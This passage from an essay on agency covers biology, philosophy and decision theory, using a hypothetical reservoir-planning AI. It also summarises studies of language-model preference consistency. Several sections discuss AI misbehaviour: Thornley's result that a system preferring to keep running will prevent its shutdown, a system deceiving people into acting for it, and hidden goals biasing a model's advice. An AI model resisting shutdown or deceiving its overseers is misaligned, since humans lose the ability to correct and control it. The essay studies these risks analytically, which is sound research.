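The treatment had not altered the worms' genes. Levin thinks the tissue stores a target shape partly in its electrical state, and that the treatment had made this target unstable. The second cut is the strongest part of the experiment because the worms had looked unchanged before it. It shows that the tissue retains some lasting state that affects regrowth, but a critic could describe that state as a faulty switch rather than a goal.

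*Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences*, from the same research programme, describes an attempt to measure a light cone directly in a simulation. Cells in virtual embryos have to arrange themselves into a target pattern, and a cell's "stress" reflects how far it is from its goal. When cells could share their stress, the farthest distance from which a cell could use information to set its later activity increased at first. This shows that researchers can quantify the light cone, but not that real tissues have goals, because the programmers supplied the target.

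Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, argue that researchers should use experiments to decide whether a system is goal-directed, whatever it is made of. They also ask whether describing it as goal-directed helps researchers discover new capabilities.

### When calling an organism an agent explains something

Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, warns that much talk of agency adds nothing. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), he calls agency, as people often use the word, a "fancy synonym for phenotypic or behavioral plasticity", meaning the ability to respond in different ways. For example, many plants grow taller in the shade, and saying that they do so as agents only redescribes what biologists already knew.

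James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne go further and call biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that explaining what an organism does by its agency is circular. Sonia Sultan, one of the biologists they criticise, replies that she and her colleagues mean something physical and testable: an organism's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating its structure and activities. This is close to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. It avoids suggesting hidden minds, but it still has to predict something that an account of the particular mechanisms would miss.

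Okasha separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the weaker claim that they behave as if they were. The weaker claim can be useful for making predictions. For example, if a female rat kills a malformed pup, a biologist who treats her as if she were trying to raise as many surviving young as possible can predict that she will do this more often when food is scarce. The prediction is just as good if the rat has no such thought and is not an agent in any deeper sense. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha asks whether statements about organisms' goals are literally true, reflect a human bias or serve as a valuable heuristic.

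The prediction about the rat comes from its specific goal, and calling the rat an agent adds nothing. Likewise, neighbours who learned only that the planner was an agent, and not what its goal was, wouldn't know what to expect.

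## The view that agency is several properties and not one

The neighbours would learn much more from hearing that an agent runs the river basin if they knew the agent was human. A human manager has goals and plans ahead. She also has to eat and stay safe, can ask whether her goals are worth having, and is sometimes torn between them. Because these properties go together in humans, people can use one word for all of them without getting confused. The planner also has goals and plans ahead, but that doesn't settle whether it has any of the other properties.

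Some philosophers conclude that "Is it an agent?" is several questions, which can have different answers. Chai and Railton, for example, would rather describe agency along several dimensions than look for one canonical definition.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its level on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. A system has some if attributing goals to it helps people to predict, understand or control it. It has more if it chooses actions by working out the value of their likely outcomes.
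- Autonomy. A system has some if it starts acting without a prompt, and more if it relies on what it has learned instead of what its designers built in.
- Efficacy. This is the ability to change the world without a human carrying out or supervising the action.
- Planning. A system has some if it has learned to value things that are useful only for getting something else later, and more if it can plan further ahead.
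- Intentionality. This is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough to have beliefs and to be able to examine one's reasons and then endorse or revise them.

Researchers can test for the higher level of goal-directedness. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then made some of them ill to give them an aversion to the pellets. Those rats pressed less when they returned to the lever. It no longer delivered pellets, so they couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing as before, because pressing had always brought food.

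Dung makes goal-directedness a condition for the other four properties. A robot that chose its movements at random might need no help to start moving or to knock things over, but it would not be an agent, because its movements would serve no purpose. An agent can have a lot of one of the other four properties and little of another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has very little efficacy but may plan and reflect as well as anyone.

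On this account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs can't be ranked. Neither inner conflict nor consciousness is one of the five dimensions. The planner's lack of inner conflict therefore doesn't lower its score, and Dung leaves open whether a system without experiences could have the highest score on all five.

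Dung assumes that artificial agents are possible, because an account that excluded them couldn't describe how AI systems differ. That is a sensible reason to use the word "agent" broadly, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only self-maintaining systems act.

Other researchers choose different dimensions. Crook also describes systems by agential profiles. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) includes a dimension for the complexity of a system's goals. It gives AlphaGo level 2 for pursuing one unified goal, and Waymo's self-driving cars level 4 because they manage subgoals, such as avoiding obstacles, on the way to a destination. The reservoir planner has a single final goal, like AlphaGo, and many subgoals, like a Waymo car, so its level would depend on which the scorer counted.

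### Longin's scale

*Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) proposes a scale of agency with distinct steps. The demanding end is Davidson's requirement that beliefs and desires cause an action in the right way, and the minimal end is Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions. Longin thinks that no current AI system meets Davidson's standard, because developers supply whatever meaning the system's states have, and that every AI system meets the minimal one. Neither standard can therefore distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot.

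He applies the minimal standard too loosely by counting any programmed goal as a norm. Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that come from the system's own continued existence. But if no AI system meets that requirement, their standard is just as useless for telling AI systems apart, so his complaint still holds.

Longin places a "minimal theory of mind" in the middle of the scale. Psychologists use this idea to explain how young children and other primates keep track of what others believe. Suppose a robot watches a woman put her keys in the left drawer. She leaves, and someone moves them to the right drawer. The robot has recorded where she last encountered the keys and predicts that she will act as if they were still there and open the left drawer. It can do this without any concept of belief. Longin suggests that this ability could support a simple kind of intentionality, which would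 place a system between one that only pursues programmed goals and a human.

A scale puts abilities in a fixed order, which an agent need not follow. A planner that dealt only with rock and rain would never need to track what anyone had seen, so it would miss Longin's middle step despite its thirty-year plans. *Active Inference* (2026) similarly criticises the standard levels of driving automation for implying that autonomy is a single spectrum when it has several dimensions. Dung's profiles avoid this problem but leave many systems unranked.

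### Capabilities without desires

The properties need not even belong to the same system. *Decomposing Agency* lists four things that an effective agent needs:

- goals;
- the capacity to act;
- an understanding of its situation;
- the capacity to plan.

People already divide the four properties between different parties. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the doctor plans and acts, but the goal comes from the patient's earlier wishes. A board of directors plans for a company whose goal the law treats as fixed. Still, people tend to assume that an AI agent will have all four together, as a human does.

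The post describes planning capacity as something that takes a situation and a goal and returns a useful action. Having this capacity doesn't require wanting the result. For example, a woman can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it.

The reservoir planner could consist of such pieces. The council keeps a one-line file that sets the goal, a rented AI model turns that goal and the gauge readings into plans, and contractors carry them out. An engineer who examined only the model would find no preference for water, since it would plan just as readily for cheap electricity, and the file alone can't act on the goal it states. Together, the parts would still buy the quarry, and changing the file would redirect them all. Someone looking for an agent therefore has to examine how the parts are connected as well as the parts themselves.

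*Decomposing Agency* doesn't claim that planners without desires would be easy to build. Developers might be unable to train a strong general planner without also giving it goals of its own, which would distort its advice. The engineers could look for this by giving the rented model many unrelated goals. If its plans for water, electricity and road repair all favoured its maker over cheaper suppliers, the engineers would have reason to suspect that it had goals of its own.

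### Beard's comparison with personal identity

If something can have some of these properties without the others, perhaps "agent" is only a convenient label for them. SJ Beard argued for this in a 2026 essay modelled on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit imagined surgeons moving each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because there are two of them, and nothing favours one over the other. Parfit thought that once we know all the physical and psychological connections between the man and the two patients, there is no further fact to know about which patient is really him.

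Beard thinks that someone who investigates a system's agency really wants to know other things about how it makes decisions and acts on them. On this view, the word "agent" summarises those facts well enough when people deal with each other, but it may mislead them about an AI system.

Beard is particularly worried about people who treat agents as a fundamentally separate kind of thing. They often take a simple model, the expected-utility maximiser, as a description of what real agents do. Humans then look like defective agents, and advanced AI seems bound to approach the ideal. The usual argument for this is that an agent can be exploited if its preferences don't fit utility maximisation. Beard objects that the argument assumes complete preferences without showing that agents must have them.

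A false picture of agency can still be useful. Beard recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The picture made people careful and had no effect on the uranium. Describing AI systems as single-minded maximisers, however, might help to make them so, because developers train them on human writing.

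One commenter replied that agency is a natural enough category because it is as useful as many other concepts in biology. This draws on a view, associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, that people have good reason to accept a category if it is useful in science. Beard answered that a natural kind should have a clear boundary or a clear underlying property. But Beard also conceded that the concept "natural kind" may itself lack a clear boundary and that a concept isn't defective if it fails to be a natural kind, which leaves little disagreement between the two.

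A zoologist who sees an unfamiliar mammal plan a route can safely infer that it also avoids injury and sometimes wavers between food and safety. The same inference about the reservoir planner could easily be wrong. "Agent" is therefore a good category for inferring other properties of mammals, but a much weaker one for a collection that includes mammals, companies and software. Both Beard and the commenter could accept this.

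The same commenter objected that Beard had attacked utility maximisation rather than agency. Many accounts of agency, including the coalition view, don't require a maximiser. Another commenter added that a looser idea of goal-driven systems remains useful for thinking about how AI might go wrong, partly because companies can make money by building such systems. Beard agreed that the target was a claim about rationality, but thought people often tacitly assume that agents will try to become rational.

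The objection that real agents aren't maximisers is correct, but it doesn't affect the comparison with Parfit. It doesn't show that agency is only a summary, and that could be true even if every agent were a perfect maximiser.

### Five systems compared

The rough scores below show how far a system can have some of these properties without the others. "Reflection" means the ability to evaluate and change one's own goals. A language-model agent is a language model that software connects to tools and runs repeatedly until it finishes a task.

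| System | Goal pursuit | Planning | Self-maintenance | Reflection | Inner conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Some: it swims towards sugar | None: it only compares now with a few seconds ago | High: it builds and repairs itself | None: it has no representation of its goals | Little: at most, a plasmid's poison works against the cell |
| Chess engine | High: it plays to win from new positions | High, but only in chess: it searches many moves ahead | None: it does nothing to stay running | None: it can't ask whether winning matters | None: one score ranks all its moves |
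| Company | High: it changes products and prices to make a profit | High: it budgets for years ahead | High: its sales pay the staff who make them | Some: its board can change its aims | High: departments can block each other |
| Language-model agent | High on many tasks: it tries another method after an error | High on some tasks: it divides long jobs into steps | Little: people host it and pay for its power | Unclear: it can criticise its goals in words, which may not change them | Unclear: it can write hesitant text without having opposed motives |
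| Reservoir planner | High: it finds a second site when a court blocks the first | Very high: it buys clay for a dam twelve years ahead | Some: it protects its computers, but only for the sake of the water | Little: it can judge its goal only by how much water it produces | None visible: parts that had settled their differences would look the same |

The chess engine plans better than the bacterium, but the bacterium maintains itself better, so Dung's rule wouldn't rank either above the other in agency, even if these were the right properties to score. Inner conflict, in the last column, also varies independently of the first two columns. The company and the chess engine both pursue goals and plan, but the company has plenty of inner conflict and the engine has none.

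The row for the language-model agent will become outdated first. Dung thought that language models had almost no autonomy or efficacy, because a chatbot waits for a prompt and returns only text. That no longer holds for a model that can run code and send emails for hours after one instruction.

### Whether the purpose selects the criterion

Different professions describe the same system in different ways. *A Phylogeny of Agents* gives the example of an ant colony, which an economist might describe as a sophisticated market. If agency is several properties, someone asking whether a system is an agent can pick out the ones that matter for her purpose.

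*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) describes agency using four characteristics chosen with harm in mind: how far a system can achieve a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it acts as if it had a measurable objective, and how far ahead it plans. The reservoir planner scores high on all four, and we can judge this without knowing whether it has inner conflict. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) warns that common tests of AI agents mix up agency with intelligence, since they measure things like reasoning and the rate of completed tasks. An adviser that reasons well but never acts could score higher on reasoning than a persistent program that reasons poorly, even though the program might cause more trouble.

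Dung is unsure how reflection affects danger. A system that could revise its goals would be harder to predict, but it might also give up a goal that required seizing power. Low scores on the other dimensions don't guarantee safety, because a system that can't act for itself might deceive people into acting for it.

Being responsible for an action requires more than having a purpose. Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew their definition of intentionality partly from American case law on intent. One part of the test scores purpose. A system at level 0 only reacts, one at level 1 can restate its goal but is easy to redirect, and one at level 4 directs itself across different contexts. The planner would score well, since it returns to its goal after every setback. But it would be odd to blame it for flooding a valley if it couldn't understand why the residents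 were owed an explanation. A court would look to whoever chose the goal and could have stopped the pumps. If one firm supplied the goal, another the planning and a third the machinery, the court would have to divide responsibility among them.

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency is a status people grant each other, and sometimes machines, when holding them to account, rather than a property of an individual. This goes too far as a general claim, because the surveyors will arrive at the second site whatever anyone calls the planner. But people do choose criteria for agency to suit their purposes, and some of those purposes are bad. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, since some of the blame for any harm could then shift from the company to the product.

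Moral standing is another distinct property, which a being has if it matters for its own sake. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems may realistically be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both in the near future, and that companies should prepare for the possibility that such systems have interests of their own. It considers three kinds of agency that might matter for moral standing. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also step back from these states and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can assess whether it has good reason for them. Moral standing also differs from moral responsibility, since a baby has moral standing although nobody can blame her for anything.

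On a functional reading of belief and desire, the planner is already an intentional agent, but its reflection is too limited to make it a clear case of the other two kinds of agent. Dung explains that reflection might be what counts because a being that examines its interests and endorses them takes an attitude of care towards them. None of the three kinds requires inner conflict, so a system without it could in principle qualify.

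*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously* objects that robust agency can't be enough without experience, because things can go well or badly for a being only if there is something it is like for the being when they do. On this view, nobody is worse off when an unconscious planner's reservoir runs dry. However, many people think a woman is harmed if her life's work fails and she never finds out. This shows at most that a harm need not be felt. The woman still cares about her work as someone with experiences, so her case doesn't show that a being that has never felt anything can be harmed. Whether the planner's goals could matter for its own sake depends on that unresolved question, which measuring its planning can't settle.

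### When a decision needs one answer

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that people still need a threshold between agents and things that merely have some agent-like qualities. They are replying to Symons and Abumusab, who think that studying dimensions and degrees is more useful. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent is something that things can be "up to", and what it does depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They think the difference affects how people should treat a system. People rely on a machine and keep safeguards in place, but they may trust an agent like themselves to act responsibly without supervision.

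One of their examples suggests that a threshold is less necessary than they think. People stop leaving mugs on tables when their cat starts pushing things off. They need to know about this habit, and they would move the mugs just as quickly for a robot that had it. Trust also depends on particular facts, such as whether a system understands the harm it could do.

The difficulty is greater when a law uses the word "agent". Suppose a statute requires a licence for any "artificial agent" that controls a river. An official with a profile of the planner has to combine its scores, but the profile doesn't show which weighting is right. On a made-up scale from 0 to 3, the planner gets 3 for planning and 0 for reflection, while a second system gets 1 and 2. Their totals are equal if both properties count the same, but the planner scores higher (6 to 4) if planning counts double and lower (3 to 5)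 if reflection does.

Lawmakers can often avoid this by regulating the property they care about. The statute could require a licence for any system that plans more than a year ahead and can operate sluices without approval, much as drink-driving laws limit alcohol in the blood without defining drunkenness. Chiappetta and Mahari intend their levels to work as thresholds of this kind. The one-year limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know what the law required.

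This solution helps less when people dispute the purpose itself. Suppose the council wants to delete the planner permanently, and a campaigner objects that the planner has interests of its own. A complete profile would show how well it plans, what it protects and how far it can examine its goal. The council and the campaigner could agree on every score and still disagree about whether deleting it would wrong anyone, and the council would have to decide anyway.

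## Whether a long-horizon optimiser could be free of inner conflict

The reservoir planner shows no inner conflict. It may never have had any, or conflicts between its parts may have been resolved before anyone observed it. The first possibility is easiest to examine in an optimiser whose workings are fully known.

### An optimiser with unlimited computing power

Marcus Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an optimiser called AIXI. It exists only on paper, because no computer could run it. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, which is just a number, and then chooses an action. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, as follows:

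1. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and discards those that contradict its observations so far.
2. It gives simpler programs more weight. As Hutter explains in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, the weight depends on the length of the shortest program that does the job, and each extra bit halves it.
3. For each action, it works out how much reward to expect under each program, assuming that it goes on choosing as well as it can.
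4. It averages these totals according to the programs' weights and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose AIXI runs the river basin, its reward is the amount of water stored, and only two programs fit the record so far. One is 20 bits long and predicts dry years, and the other is 22 bits long and predicts wet ones, so their weights are 80 and 20 per cent. In dry years, a deep dam would store 10 units of water and a wide dam 6. In wet years, the deep dam would store 5 and the wide dam 30.

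- deep dam: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9
- wide dam: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 30 = 10.8

AIXI builds the wide dam, although the deep one would be better if the more likely program were correct. It trades success in dry years for success in wet ones, and the weights it gives the programs set the rate of exchange. The program that predicts dry years only describes the weather, so it has no preference for the deep dam and cannot resist the decision. Like Kant's holy will, AIXI has no contrary motive to overcome, though its goal could be foolish.

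### What the planner must, may and cannot have

Of the five things that people call conflict, the planner must have trade-offs, because money spent on clay can't also buy pumps.

A long-horizon optimiser may have competing processes, and any that someone could build probably will. Hutter describes a version of AIXI with limits on program length and computing time, but its work roughly doubles with every extra bit of length it allows. With programs of up to 300 bits, it would have to check about 10⁹⁰ of them, which no computer could do. A real planner has to take shortcuts. It might use one program to forecast floods and another to plan water storage, and the first might output an instruction to open a sluice while the second outputs one to close it. If a fixed rule selects between these outputs, the programs compete without having aims of their own.

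The planner's parts may also bargain, but only over how to meet its standard. If two parts had different final goals and could each veto the planner's choices, those choices would depend on the latest deal between them. The system as a whole would become a long-horizon optimiser only once the parts had agreed on a fixed trade-off between those goals.

Felt struggle is possible too, since nothing in the definition of a long-horizon optimiser rules out experience.

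A long-horizon optimiser has a stable standard by definition, so a shifting standard can't make its choices inconsistent. It can still change its mind when it learns something new. The definition excludes some systems that apply the same formula every day, because they can still reverse their choices without learning anything new.

### How discounting can set a system against its later self

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that weakness of will comes largely from the way people discount the future. In a simple version of his formula, an amount A that arrives after D days is worth A/(1 + D) now. Suppose a woman can have 50 pounds on day 10 or 80 pounds on day 15. The table compares Ainslie's formula with one that multiplies value by 0.95 for each day of delay.

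| Formula and viewpoint | 50 pounds on day 10 | 80 pounds on day 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A/(1 + D), seen from day 0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| A/(1 + D), seen from day 10 | 50 | 13.3 |
| 0.95 per day, seen from day 0 | 29.9 | 37.1 |
| 0.95 per day, seen from day 10 | 50 | 61.9 |

With Ainslie's formula, she plans on day 0 to wait for the 80 pounds, but by day 3 the earlier payment is already worth slightly more to her (6.25 against 6.15), and on day 10 she takes the 50. With the constant daily factor, the later payment is always worth about 24 per cent more than the earlier one, so she never changes her mind and this source of conflict disappears.

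Whether the reversal involves inner conflict depends on what she does about it. If she just takes the 50 pounds, a single formula has produced both choices. But on day 0 she has a reason to prevent herself from switching later, and by her own formula it would be worth paying up to about 45 pence that day to do so. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of someone who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys where she will be too lazy to look at midnight. Ainslie treats a person's earlier and later selves as parties that bargain with each other. Preventing the switch fits inner conflict better than the reversal alone does, because she is then working against a motive she knows she will have, and her two selves exchange earlier money for later money at different rates.

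Artificial agents can have the same problem. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) work out which discount functions make an optimiser change its plans. They also use an approach from game theory to prove that an optimiser that knows it will change its plans still has a rational policy. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested several discount functions on simulated agents that could take a small reward immediately or go after a larger, delayed one. Agents with a constant discount factor always kept to their plans. Agents with a hyperbolic function, which has the same general shape as Ainslie's, kept to theirs at every setting but one. At that setting, the agent always planned to take the small reward once more and then leave for the larger one, so it never left.

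A constant discount factor makes a system consistent but can also make it short-sighted. With a factor of 0.95 per day, a planner would value a litre of water in thirty years at less than one part in 10²⁴⁰ of a litre today, and would ignore it. Under Ainslie's formula, it would still be worth about one part in 11,000.

The planner avoids both problems because it cares about the water level on one fixed date and doesn't discount it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that an agent which plans for a fixed lifetime is consistent over time, unlike one that always looks the same distance ahead. Suppose a second planner always cares about the level thirty years ahead. In year one it might divert a stream to raise the level in year thirty-one, then undo the work in year two because the diversion would lower the level in year thirty-two.

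### Why capable systems might lose their conflicts

A system that starts with inner conflict may have reasons to get rid of it. One argument uses a "money pump", a series of trades in which anyone with circular preferences loses money. Suppose the planner owns the west quarry but prefers the east quarry to the west, the north to the east, and the west to the north. If it pays 1,000 pounds for each swap, after three swaps it owns the west quarry again and is 3,000 pounds poorer. It could have spent that money on clay, so it has a reason to remove the cycle from its preferences.

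This argument is weaker than it looks, because the planner could keep its circular preferences and refuse the third swap. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that has no preference between two options, such as the friends who shared a pizza. They refused to swap mushroom for anchovy in either direction, so nobody could take their money through repeated swaps.

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that such gaps are unstable, since both friends did better once they gave up their vetoes and got pepperoni instead of mushroom. The same argument applies whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once no such trio remains, the options fall into tiers. The system has no preference between options in the same tier but always prefers a higher tier to a lower one, so a single score can describe its choices. A designer or a training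 process could also fill the gaps in advance, without any planning by the system.

Far-sighted motives add to this pressure because weakening short-sighted ones would help satisfy them, as in the hangover example from a comment on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*. A person can't simply delete a liking for parties, but a program that can edit its own code might be able to. A far-sighted motive would have to control the program for long enough to make the change. The program would also have to identify what to change, which is hard in a neural network, where a motive may not have a location of its own.

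### Thornley's case for keeping gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants AI systems to keep some gaps in their preferences, and *Why Not Subagents?* was partly a response to his proposal. He worries about systems that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button, and he sets out his argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He assumes, among other things, that the system's preferences are never circular and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its last choice. He proves that a system which prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and that a system with the opposite preference will reliably get itself shut down.

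A system that was exactly indifferent between shutting down early and shutting down late would not try to bring about either, but one extra litre of water on either side would give it a preference. Thornley therefore proposes training systems to have a gap in their preferences here, meaning a lack of preference that remains when one option improves slightly. Suppose the planner could stop in year ten with 5 million cubic metres of water, or run until year thirty and finish with 9 million. If it has a gap between these options, adding a million to either figure won't give it a preference. It would still prefer 6 million to 5 million if it was going to stop in year ten anyway.

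A system with gaps in its preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. It might swap pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom, with no preference between the two options in either swap, and end up with mushroom even though it prefers pepperoni. Thornley has pointed out that the system can prevent this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

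The two friends in the pizza example miss out on gains because they refuse every swap that they don't both prefer. A single agent with gaps in its preferences need not follow that rule. If it can foresee the offers, it can adopt a plan that starts with mushroom and ends with pepperoni, without forming a new preference about anchovy. In that setting it would act much like a maximiser, and an observer might notice the gap only when the offers changed.

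*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) raises a problem for keeping the gaps by showing that some kinds of incomplete preferences conflict with two attractive principles. One is independence, which the bargainer who tossed a coin between writing and climbing violated. The other, Negative Dominance, is roughly that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

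Suppose a planner cares about two reservoirs and has no rate of exchange between them. It can have 4 units of water in each, or toss a coin that puts 10 units in one and none in the other. The toss gives each reservoir 5 units on average, which is a reason to prefer it. But the planner has no preference between 4 units in each and either result of the toss. If it prefers the toss, it violates Negative Dominance, which requires it to prefer at least one of those results to 4 units in each.

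Thornley's proposal is a reason to doubt that capable systems must have complete preferences, but not a reason to expect inner conflict in them. His system has no fixed rate for trading off stopping early against stopping late, but it also has no motive to favour either.

### Conflicts that arise along the way

A system that starts with one complete standard can acquire inner conflict when it delegates work. For example, a planner might run copies of its software in distant valleys and give each one a target that is easy to check, such as hours of pumping. If a landslide makes one copy's pumping useless, the copy may keep pumping anyway. If it also controls the valley's only power line, the planner has to offer it something to stop. This bargaining is an inner conflict if the copy counts as part of the planner.

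The planner could reduce this risk by giving every copy its full goal instead of a local target. The copies would then have nothing to bargain over, but they might still interfere with each other until they shared their information, like honeybee scouts that have visited different nest sites.

The planner's own goal may also lose its clear meaning, as happened to Ngo's medieval believer. Suppose an earthquake splits the reservoir into two lakes, one behind the old dam and the other covering most of the old bed. The planner could give each lake some probability of being the real reservoir, but no future measurement will reveal which one is. It needs a rate of exchange between water in the two lakes, which its goal doesn't specify. Until it chooses a rate, it has two opposed motives and no settled way to weigh them, which is inner conflict.

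The optimiser could end the conflict immediately by counting every cubic metre of water equally. It could also count only the lake behind the dam, which would lead it to build in different places. Its original goal favours neither choice, so it would have decided part of its standard for itself. AIXI never faces this problem because it receives its reward as a number and doesn't have to decide what the number measures.

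### What experiments on trained models measured

The largest study of consistency in language models' preferences suggests that conflicts fade as models improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a score to each outcome, allowing for random noise. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled trios of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, compared with a quarter if choices were random. When answering open questions, the largest models picked their highest-scoring outcome more than 60 per cent of the time.

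Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. They left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Among the rest, a hyperbolic formula fitted larger models better than smaller ones, while a constant monthly discount fitted larger models worse. They conclude that these models place considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting also leads people to abandon their plans. The experiment didn't test whether the models would do this, because one of the two payments was always immediate. The models never received any money, so they may also have been imitating how people talk about it.

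In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test, in which 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to start on the one they chose. When the tasks were Quora questions, more capable models again produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some models strongly favoured the option in a particular position, first or second, which can produce cycles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was too weak to rule out chance. For occupational tasks, no clear trend remained. A model that always picks the first option will appear to have inconsistent preferences in such a test without having opposed motives.

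*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports a different kind of inconsistency in seven models that anyone can download. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All seven models broke this rule more often than one noisy ranking could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. In a moral dilemma about a runaway car, one model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

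A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such cycles. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often predicted choices better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, one model needed only one ranking and another needed almost five, the most the analysis allowed.

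Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", which suggests a coalition of bargaining parts, but they also found mixtures of rankings when they asked which of two US cities was larger. In one model, two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent placed Denver third among 50 cities, while the ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. This looks like confusion about Denver, and there is no reason to think that part of the model wants Denver to be large. They make no claim about the mechanism, and acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons together could look like separate rankings.

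The way researchers ask a question can also create apparent inconsistency. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on judgements about flights, apartments and hotels, and found that different types of question produced conflicting answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' answers to personality questionnaires changed with the language of the prompt or the order of the questions.

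Consistent preferences don't guarantee consistent actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. If the second model instead answers 98 and 102 equally often, its error falls to 4 but its incoherence is still 1. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming more coherent in this sense.

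The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each question. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder problems take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. In one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

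They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it consistently. A planner with this problem might have a constant goal and still buy the wrong quarry one year in five.

Variance by itself is not evidence of inner conflict. A die has no motives, yet its result varies from throw to throw, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. A lack of variance doesn't rule out conflict either, because two departments with opposing aims that reach the same compromise every time would show no variance. To detect conflict, a researcher would have to show that two motives push a system in opposite directions and that changing the strength of one changes the outcome.

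### What training is likely to produce

A long-horizon optimiser without inner conflict is possible in principle. The theoretical agent AIXI has none, and neither does a working chess engine that ranks every move by one score, though the engine plans over shorter periods. A long-horizon optimiser could also avoid inner conflict if its goal never needed reinterpreting or came with instructions for reinterpreting it.

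Training may not produce a system that consistently optimises a fixed goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that developers will find it hard to train one because almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal. Rarity alone doesn't show that training will be hard, since almost none of those behaviours amount to writing working software either, and training has produced models that write it. Their better argument is that small deviations add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When they averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. A planner can't use averaging to fix a dam it has already built in the wrong place, though it can check its plans before building. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent pursuit of the wrong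 goal could become the main source of error.

Developers can't wait thirty years before rewarding a model, so any concern for the distant future has to develop from rewards for much quicker results. Training also puts little pressure on a model to resolve a conflict that never lowers its reward. For example, a model trained to be frank about medicine and tactful about people's feelings can lack a consistent way to weigh the two when someone asks about her own illness. If such questions are common in training, the model will probably learn one. Otherwise, the first person to ask may get a different answer each time.

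Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models have already settled one conflict of this kind by trading off two opposing considerations. Their models preferred questions where an answer could be very helpful and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The first feature raised a question's rating on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, by 204 points, and the second lowered it by 310. If the effects simply add up, a question with both features would rate 106 points lower than a similar question with neither, and a model choosing between the two would pick it about 35 per cent of the time.

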